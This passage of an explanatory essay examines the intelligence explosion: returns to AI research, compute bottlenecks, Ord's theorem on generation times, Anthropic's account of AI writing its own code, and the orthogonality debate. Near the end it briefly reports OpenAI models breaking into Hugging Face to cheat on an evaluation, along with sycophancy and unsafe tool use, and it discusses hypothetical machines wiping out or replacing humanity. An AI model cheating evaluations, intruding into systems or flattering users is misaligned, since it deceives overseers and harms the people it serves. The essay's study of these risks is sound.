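| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Tadepalli's own estimate, published in October, is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. It is based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff growing about 2.4-fold. On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, barely above the twofold gain needed to sustain the process.

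The central estimates are so close to 1 that modest changes in the data reverse the answer. Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort, but laboratories have also used much more compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total effort, including this compute, has grown threefold a year. With that figure, Tadepalli's efficiency growth gives a ratio of 0.84. With the same figure for effort, the ratio is 2.1 if efficiency has grown tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

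The periods also differ, since Tadepalli's main figure for efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures mostly start in late 2022. The efficiency figure is an average of four widely varying estimates, and both the highest and the lowest come from Gundlach's team. The highest is a 3.2-fold annual improvement in running costs. The lowest, about 9 per cent a year, counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. If those were the only improvements that could continue without additional compute, the returns ratio would be about 0.1, and an explosion at fixed compute could not happen.

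### More designers or better ones

Tadepalli also objects to the equation itself because it treats research effort as a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

The alternative model separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. A fixed number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks if capability improves without efficiency.

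To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizon and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. This gives capability a returns ratio of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. A simulation that drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times met both the efficiency and capability conditions in 49 per cent of cases. Only efficiency fell short in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in 7 per cent.

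Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The figure may be too high, because METR's tasks are mostly ones a computer can check, and the share of research that AI can do will grow more slowly if tasks that require judgement are harder to automate. It could also be too low, because the model leaves out machines that surpass the best human researchers. The model would treat an AI that chose research directions better than anyone alive only as a more efficient worker at that task.

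This omission matters a great deal for Chalmers's thesis, which is about better designers, because the growth equation is mainly about having more of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same observation and calls the growth in the equation a "labour explosion". It treats the result as something of a lower bound, since machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. That is reasonable if greater intelligence makes research easier, but nobody has measured how much easier, and Cunningham and colleagues say the returns to intelligence are poorly understood.

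### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to directly measure the effect of better AI on research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At fixed training compute, doubling the efficiency of AI software should raise a model's score by about 4.5 points. They put the returns ratio at 1, so research effort must also double for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra point would therefore have to increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

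The actual figure has been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the software would raise research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and they think the fourfold figure is an overestimate.

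But 9 per cent is an average, and the effect has probably grown. If the first eight points had each raised productivity by only 3 per cent, the last eight must have raised it by more than 15 per cent each to produce a fourfold gain. A rate above 15 per cent is enough to cross the threshold. There is no data on the individual points, but usage has shifted quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

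The loop could also weaken because some programs are already close to a natural limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the software until little room for improvement remains.

Because λ and β can change in this way, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. Whether the returns ratio is above or below 1 this year, it could later rise as machines take over more of the research or fall as easy improvements run out. Thorstad's complaint that Turing represents only one moment in the history of computing therefore applies equally to estimates that favour the sceptics.

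Better data would still narrow the range. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all five of the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. AI companies could supply much of the missing information by publishing how much compute they used to train their models.

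## Bottlenecks and the time each cycle takes

The growth equation for AI research assumes that better software immediately speeds up the next improvement. But every round of improvement takes time, and some of that work may not speed up at all. This matters most for the speed explosion described by Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which speed becomes infinite after four years only because each doubling halves the time to the next. Chalmers treats a speed explosion as logically separate from an intelligence explosion. The two could still reinforce each other, because a faster designer finishes the next design sooner.

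### Thinking time and waiting time

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts the roboticist Hans Moravec's finding that machine speed can become infinite in a finite time even if it grows more slowly than by doubling each generation. Suppose the first cycle takes a year and the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first. The cycles then take 1 year, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total time grows without limit and the speed never becomes infinite.

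Both versions assume the machines spend all their time thinking. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 18 months of thinking and a six-month wait while a factory makes the new chips. Faster machines would shorten the thinking, but the factory would still take six months.

| Doubling | Thinking only | With a six-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 12 months | 15 months |
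| Third | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 7.1 months |
| Tenth | about a day and a half | 6.0 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| Twenty doublings in total | 4.0 years | 13.0 years |

A fixed delay of six months in each cycle prevents the machines from reaching infinite speed in a finite time, because they can never complete more than two cycles a year. But their speed still eventually doubles every six months, a thousandfold gain every five years. The delay is therefore a good objection to a singularity in the strict sense, but a much weaker one to an intelligence explosion.

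### If nine-tenths of the work takes no time

A similar calculation applies to the work within one cycle. If a research project takes ten months and nine months of the work become instantaneous, the project still takes one month, so it is only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

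| Share of the work that speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Thorstad uses this point against the singularity, crediting it to the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. He argues that better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and supply energy, and that nobody should expect all of these to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. At one point he says that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports only a weaker claim, because research could still go ten times faster despite a bottleneck.

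The slow share of the work can also shrink. In their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion and colleagues consider what happens if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The same number of researchers then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so research effort can grow exponentially even though people are always needed. If the human share falls from a tenth to a twentieth and then a fortieth, the highest possible speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40. Tasks that are automated late are therefore a much smaller obstacle than tasks that machines can never speed up.

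Aghion and colleagues also discuss limits that remain after full automation. Good ideas may get harder to find, and some essential inputs may hardly improve however intelligent the machines are. In that case, growth depends on "what is essential but hard to improve". For example, computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get.

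How much such inputs matter depends on how easily others can replace them, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, so a shortage of one limits output however plentiful the others are, while inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a lack of another. Aghion and colleagues found that at exactly 1, growth can become infinite at a finite date even if people still do some of the work. In their example, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and doubling the stock of ideas raises the flow of new ideas by about 41 per cent. Growth then becomes infinite at a finite date if the same doubling also raises production by more than 41 per cent.

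For the economy as a whole, experience favours the sceptics. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times more productive. He attributes this to "weak links", essential tasks that improve slowly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the American economy and show that, in their model, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. But an intelligence explosion requires only AI research to speed up, not every part of the economy, and most AI research consists of thinking, programming and running experiments on computers.

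### Compute for experiments

Experiments are the most plausible bottleneck in AI research. A thousand automated researchers may propose better training methods every hour, but if they have enough chips for only ten large tests a month, most of their ideas will have to wait to be tested. But better researchers might waste fewer tests on bad ideas, or get the same information from smaller ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can easily replace workers with compute should then use much more compute per employee.

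Compute and labour are good substitutes by this test, with an elasticity of 2.58. When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee.

However, the models grew too, so an experiment close to the size of the best model needed more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

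With an elasticity above 1, an explosion is possible on a fixed stock of chips if the returns to research are high enough. With an elasticity below 1, research effort on those chips has an upper limit, and growth can explode only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

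The data cannot settle which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements. The weakest number is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor in every year, the elasticities would not change, but if the true ratio shifted over time, the second elasticity estimate could be badly wrong.

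Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their own earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Small experiments can ease the bottleneck. If researchers can predict how a method will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. An AI that was better at these predictions would need fewer large experiments. But the Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the size of the training run, and a method that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only when there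 is enough training compute to exploit them. With a fixed number of chips, progress would then stop even if the machines kept inventing better algorithms.

Tadepalli explicitly leaves compute bottlenecks out of the model in which 49 per cent of simulations met the conditions for an explosion. If experiments and labour are strong complements, that share is too high. Even with a compute bottleneck, AI progress could continue at a pace set by new chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

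### When growth reaches infinity

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, the time needed to train a new model, and the production loop has the longest, because companies have to build new factories. Even if better software alone cannot sustain an intelligence explosion, better software and better chips together might, though more slowly.

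Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, focuses on these delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He considers generation time, the time one full cycle of self-improvement takes, to be neglected. Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord compares the real process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. In AI research, each step can take months or years.

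Ord first shows how growth can outrun every exponential curve without ever reaching infinity, as Kurzweil's exponential of an exponential does. This happens if ability *A* grows at a rate of *A* times the natural logarithm of *A*. Starting from 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. He thinks this could happen if, for example, researchers became slightly more productive as their numbers grew. It is still a rare case in continuous models, because slightly faster growth leads to infinity and slightly slower growth leads to an ordinary exponential.

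When improvement comes in separate steps, the normal case is growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. A finite number of finite gains is finite, so the machines would have to complete infinitely many cycles before a given date to reach infinite ability by then. By Ord's theorem, ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Even enormous gains per cycle are therefore not enough if generation times shrink too slowly to have a finite total.

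He gives an example on each side. In both, suppose that ability starts at 1 and the first cycle takes a year.

In his example where ability stays finite, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years and multiplies ability, *A*, by 2 to the power *A*. Ability goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth cycle it is a number with 620 digits. But the cycle times add up without limit, so ability is finite at every date.

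In the other, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/*n* to ability. The cycle times now add up to about 100.6 years. The total gain grows slowly but without limit, so ability becomes infinite after that time.

These examples also show that the theorem implies little about speed. The process that never reaches infinity has a 620-digit result after just over two years, while the one that does is only at about 70 after fifty years and a little over 500 after a hundred. If AI++ required an ability of 1,000, the first process would get there within two years and the second only in the last months before it reaches infinity. Ord acknowledges that his categories describe what happens in the infinite long run and may not fit a real process that stops earlier. The theorem is a strong argument against predicting infinity from a few accelerating data points,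 but it does little to show that superintelligence is far off.

Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Economists would usually model this as hyperbolic growth. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but still be finite at every later date. For it to become infinite at a finite date, the generation time must shrink towards zero, not just the doubling time.

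### The phases Ord expects

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the program that manages its own tools in seconds, but a better training process takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the system changes.

Some evidence supports this. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviewed systems that revise their own answers, instructions or code without human help. Most stopped improving quickly, some after only a few rounds. Models often failed to correct their own reasoning when they had no outside information about which answers were right, and even the most elaborate systems relied on tests that people had designed. Short loops have tended to stall, but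 much of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024 and does not show that stalling is inevitable.

If generation time does have a minimum and each cycle improves ability by the same percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of it. Generation times fall, and growth is faster than exponential.
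3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again but much faster than in the first phase.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows and levels off.

The example with the six-month wait goes through the second and third of these phases. The ceiling could lie at the physical limits of intelligence or far below them, such as at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks. The third phase also depends on each cycle bringing the same percentage gain. If each cycle added the same absolute amount instead, growth would become linear once generation times stopped falling.

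Ord stresses that none of this makes fast AI progress safe. If automation made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. A system expected in thirty years would arrive in three, without a singularity in the strict sense or even a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

### What AI does at the leading laboratories

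The most detailed public account of AI doing AI research is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude also reviews some of the code, and Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website.

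Claude is very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly tests this by giving each new model a program that trains a small AI and asking it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these results depend on how inefficient the original program was and do not mean that real training runs are 52 times faster.

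AI agents have also completed an open-ended project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. One would expect this if full-scale tests, which need a lot of compute, were a bottleneck, but a single case cannot establish that they are.

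Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human task. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64 per cent of research decisions, but Anthropic had deliberately picked those 129 moments because the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. At another 127 moments, when the human's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged both sets. The comparison is useful for measuring one model against another, but it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

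### Code written and progress gained

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in the amount of code its engineers add almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. Counting code also overstates gains outside the laboratories. GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about one billion changes in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026, but few users, if any, would say that software became fourteen times better.

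AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic did not gain four years of progress, because it had put up with the errors rather than spend that much of an engineer's time on them.

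Studies of productivity give lower figures than counts of code. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 researchers. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May reported gains of 1.4× to 2×. Both figures are people's own estimates, which can be too high. An earlier METR study measured the effect of AI on experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that it made them less productive. Today's models are far better, so that result no longer describes their effect, but it is still a reason to want measurements as well as surveys.

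Even if staff output did rise fourfold, research would not become four times faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. They also show that if a company spends efficiently, each input's share of spending indicates how much it contributes. If salaries' share stays at a third, quadrupling staff output multiplies research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. That is about 3 per cent per point on Epoch's index, compared with 9 if the whole fourfold gain counts as research effort, and with the 15 needed for the loop to sustain itself. The true figure would be lower if labour and experiments are strong complements, and higher if they are good substitutes.

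Amdahl's law already limits some of the gain. Claude writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can check it, so human review has become a bottleneck. More capable reviewers could ease it, but someone still has to decide which results to trust and when to abandon an idea. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists the belief that AI research is just programming as a common forecasting mistake. Ord thinks even instantaneous programming might not change the timelines much.

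Favaro and Clark reply that few advances in AI come from a brilliant new idea like the Transformer, and that most come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people need to do only the small part of the work that sets the direction, each researcher can steer many more projects. This argument is persuasive about how much work AI can take over, but less so about the pace of progress, because scaling something up requires chips and the extra projects all compete for them.

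Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Clark put the chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. In 2025 METR had asked experts and forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that AI progress, measured by the combined growth of training compute and software efficiency, would become three times faster by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20 per cent, and the forecasters' was 8 per cent. Both forecasts could prove accurate, because an AI that trained its successor without help would remove people from the cycle but would not necessarily shorten the training run. If that run took three months on all the available chips, the next generation would still be at least three months away.

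## What greater intelligence would be good for

An AI that trained its own successor without human help would be a landmark in any forecast of growing ability, but that would not settle whether people should welcome it. A system that can design molecules can design medicines or nerve agents, and its score on a chemistry test would be the same either way. Even an accurate forecast of machine intelligence up to 2100 would leave open whether life will be better or worse by then.

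### Value for me and value for the world

Chalmers distinguishes the subjective value of a world after the singularity, which is how good it would be for oneself and the people one cares about, from its objective value, which is how good it would be from a roughly neutral standpoint. Objective value includes moral value.

The human and neutral standpoints often lead to the same judgment. Ending disease and poverty would be good from either, and destroying all sentient life would be bad. The judgments differ if people die out and far more intelligent and complex artificial minds replace them. This would be a disaster for the people and for anyone who cares about them, but Chalmers sees a case for calling it an improvement from the neutral standpoint, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. If each new mind were worth a hundred times as much as a human one,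 eight billion of them would make the world a hundred times better, and the human deaths would hardly affect the total.

That premise is hard to accept, because it also implies that a brilliant person's life is worth more than an ordinary person's. The new minds could also be superintelligent without feeling anything, in which case it is hard to see who would benefit. Even if the premise is false, a neutral observer might prefer the new minds for some other reason, such as their greater happiness. Chalmers leaves the question open.

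### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that nobody can count on a superintelligence to work out what is valuable and then act on it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. An extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

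Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is useful whatever the end is. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is compatible with objective moral truths. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, but he points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. A machine could likewise plan brilliantly without being able to fully grasp moral truths.

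The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people who treat it as a claim about what is likely will overestimate the chance of hostile AI. Someone could build a chess program that tries to lose, but that doesn't make such a program likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more modest version, that training a very capable system does not guarantee it will have any particular goal, such as human welfare. This version is enough to show that we can't count on intelligence alone to make a machine good.

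Bostrom's one claim about likelihood is that it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values. This was more plausible in 2012, when people imagined programmers writing a goal into the machine. Developers now start by training language models on human writing, which is full of human values and contains very little about counting sand.

### Mitchell's objection

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, a New York Times essay, Mitchell (2019) objected to an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people tell a superintelligent climate control system to bring carbon dioxide back to pre-industrial levels, and it decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell pointed out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom and social skills, so the imagined machine is supposed to surpass people at both,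 yet it lacks common sense.

Mitchell ties intelligence to emotions and social life, as she does in her later account of the four fallacies. She therefore expects a generally intelligent machine to develop its objectives along with its other abilities, by living in human society. She thinks its common sense and social judgement would restrain how it pursued those objectives. She also suspects that the biases people regard as flaws help make them generally intelligent. She admits she can't prove this.

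Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, published in October 2019, Russell replied that the machine might understand those problems well but would have no reason to care if its goals did not include avoiding them. He added that making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

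Mitchell and Russell debated on a podcast in February 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), Russell defended the motion that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. The Computing Community Consortium reports that he compared a machine with a fixed objective to King Midas, whose wish turned his food and family to gold. Mitchell replied that superintelligence was too far off to be a short-term threat to human existence, and that surveillance and biased or untrustworthy systems deserved attention. She also argued that a machine that used all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call its intelligence superhuman.

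*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the debate, concludes that the two used "intelligent" differently. Russell meant able to steer the future toward a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly and helpful. This is a little unfair to Mitchell, whose essay also claims that no machine could become so capable without acquiring human values. Her case depends on that factual claim, because if she is right only about the word, the climate machine could still kill everyone even though it shouldn't be called superintelligent.

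Today's language models give the factual claim some support. They learn from human culture and usually grasp what people mean, not only what they literally ask for. A model asked to reduce a family's carbon emissions, for example, does not suggest getting rid of the family. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on an evaluation, and systems capable of the break-in could very likely have worked out that nobody wanted it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) notes that models have become dramatically more capable in three years but still have faults such as unsafe tool use and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These faults are much less serious than wanting to wipe out humanity, but they suggest that models' conduct does not automatically improve in step with their abilities.

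*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports Mitchell with an argument from biology. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both served survival and growth, so the paper calls a complete separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. This may be true of animals, but an animal's values are its own and can harm other species, as a fox's interest in chickens does. Chalmers similarly warns that artificial systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction would not be especially likely to defer to other species.

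### Whether a machine could think better of its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, found the same ambiguity in the standard argument that AI could end humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities at a higher level, while the second holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a mind that surpasses people in virtually every domain should be able to do so too. A Go program cannot, but it also has no information about anything beyond the board, and they ask how such a system would ever become a threat to humanity. They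 still think badly designed instrumental AI could do a great deal of damage.

Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a machine needs some standard to judge its goal by. Suppose a paperclip maximiser evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Because its goal is still to make paperclips, it compares the two options by how many paperclips each would produce. Preserving ecosystems would normally produce fewer, so it goes on making paperclips.

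The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not judge both goals by some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that the machine's final goal would then have been that measure all along, rather than paperclips. He does allow exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

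Häggström's reasoning is sound for a machine with one clear and fixed final goal, but some intelligent machines probably would not have one. He concedes that people may not have final goals at all, and he attributes their flexibility to confusion about what they want. Language models seem closer to people in this respect, since their training gives them many tendencies that can conflict. If such a system reflected on its aims, it might well revise them, as Müller and Cannon expect. But their argument gives no reason to think the new aims would be better for people than the old ones.

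### Hume, Kant and a morality explosion

Chalmers traces this dispute back to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that values are independent of reason, so a perfectly rational system could value anything. Kant thought some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence correlates with rationality, an intelligence explosion should bring what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion", and superintelligent machines would also be supermoral.

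Chalmers sees several reasons why greater intelligence might not make a system more moral. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant may also have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a brilliant planner could lack that kind. Even if intelligence does influence values, it need not make them more moral. Chalmers leans toward Hume's view but is not certain. He notes that discussions of AI tend to assume a design that separates goals from reasoning, and that it is not obvious that every AI or the human mind works that way.

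Thorstad raises the possibility that greater general intelligence would improve moral reasoning, which would count against the orthogonality thesis. But he adds the condition that the machine must have suitable moral motivation. On Hume's view, reasoning alone could never supply that motivation.

Even a morality explosion might not be good for people. Chalmers says that if intelligence shapes values, designers will find it harder to control the values of later systems, which might reject human teaching as irrational. He also thinks we could presumably expect supermoral machines to be benign. But such machines might judge from a neutral standpoint and, if complex minds do matter more, conclude that they ought to replace us. Müller and Cannon briefly consider the possibility that ending the human species would be the most ethical course, and say that we should then probably not call it a risk,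 though the people concerned might still see it as one.

### More science without more happiness or wisdom

An explosion in scientific ability could cure diseases and relieve a great deal of suffering, but it would not necessarily make people happier, even if machines never harmed anyone. Chalmers suggests that living through an intelligence explosion could be bad for people because of constant competition and instability, or because some intellectual work would come to seem pointless. If a machine settled the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician who had spent thirty years on it would learn the answer but no longer have the problem to work on. Even machines that could create happy systems would have to choose to do so, which again depends on their values.

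*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes how progress can continue without the things that made it worthwhile. In the past, progress towards one goal of mathematics usually helped the others, but the goals may diverge if AI optimises one or two of them too hard. For example, a department might once have proved ten theorems a year and trained five students in the process. With AI, it might prove a thousand but train nobody, because it no longer needs students. The number of theorems, a fair guide to the department's performance for decades, would suddenly become a very bad one.

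Chalmers expects intelligence to correlate better with calculation than with wisdom. *Architectural Wisdom* distinguishes intelligence, which pursues a given goal, from wisdom, which governs that pursuit. The paper grants that smarter systems, on average, take better account of the long term and of the people affected. But it adds that wisdom, unlike intelligence, has no benchmarks yet, only evidence from individual cases. Developers make the fastest progress where a computer can check the answers, so scientific ability could pull further ahead of wisdom even if nothing prevents a machine from being wise.

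### Surviving as an upload

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for people in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation from the machines, life as their inferiors, or integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He prefers integration. Because brains are so slow, he thinks integration would probably require people to give them up in the long run and upload their minds to computers.

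How much people could gain from uploading depends on whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. If it were not conscious, it would be hard to see any value in its survival. If it were conscious but a different person, the original person would be dead, even though a neutral observer might think that little had been lost.

Chalmers asks what would happen to a person's consciousness if surgeons replaced their neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. The person's behaviour would never change. Their consciousness would either vanish suddenly when one tiny part was replaced, fade while they insisted that nothing had changed, or remain throughout. Chalmers finds the first two implausible and concludes that a good enough upload would be conscious. Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological disagree. The person's own reports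 can't show who is right, because the chips would produce the same words whatever the person felt. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers acknowledged that fading consciousness would be strange but not logically impossible.

Chalmers gives two arguments about identity that lead to opposite conclusions. In the first, a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and creates a digital version of him. Dave is still in his own body, so the digital version seems to be only a copy. If it is, destroying Dave's brain during the scan would not turn the copy into Dave.

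In the second, surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial, but he does not seem to have died in any of them. If he can survive this over years, it is hard to see why he could not survive it over hours, over seconds, or all at once. Philosophers disagree about similar cases. In a 2009 survey of 931 professionals, 38 per cent accepted or leaned toward the view that a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt them from new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person would die.

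The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that an uploaded person could jump from Australia to the United States without passing through the places in between, which objects do not do. Chalmers answered that a university can make such a jump when it is moved to another town by decree. Barry Dainton, another commentator, thought people would survive gradual uploading because their stream of consciousness would continue, but would not survive a procedure that destroyed the brain and broke the stream.

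Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest kind. By 2012 he was somewhat more sympathetic to the view that there are no deep facts about survival, only various connections between earlier and later selves. The psychologist Susan Blackmore holds a strong version of this view, in which special concern for one's own future is not rational. Chalmers leaned toward her version but found this concern impossible to give up. He said that if people came to care about their uploads as they care about their future biological selves, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.

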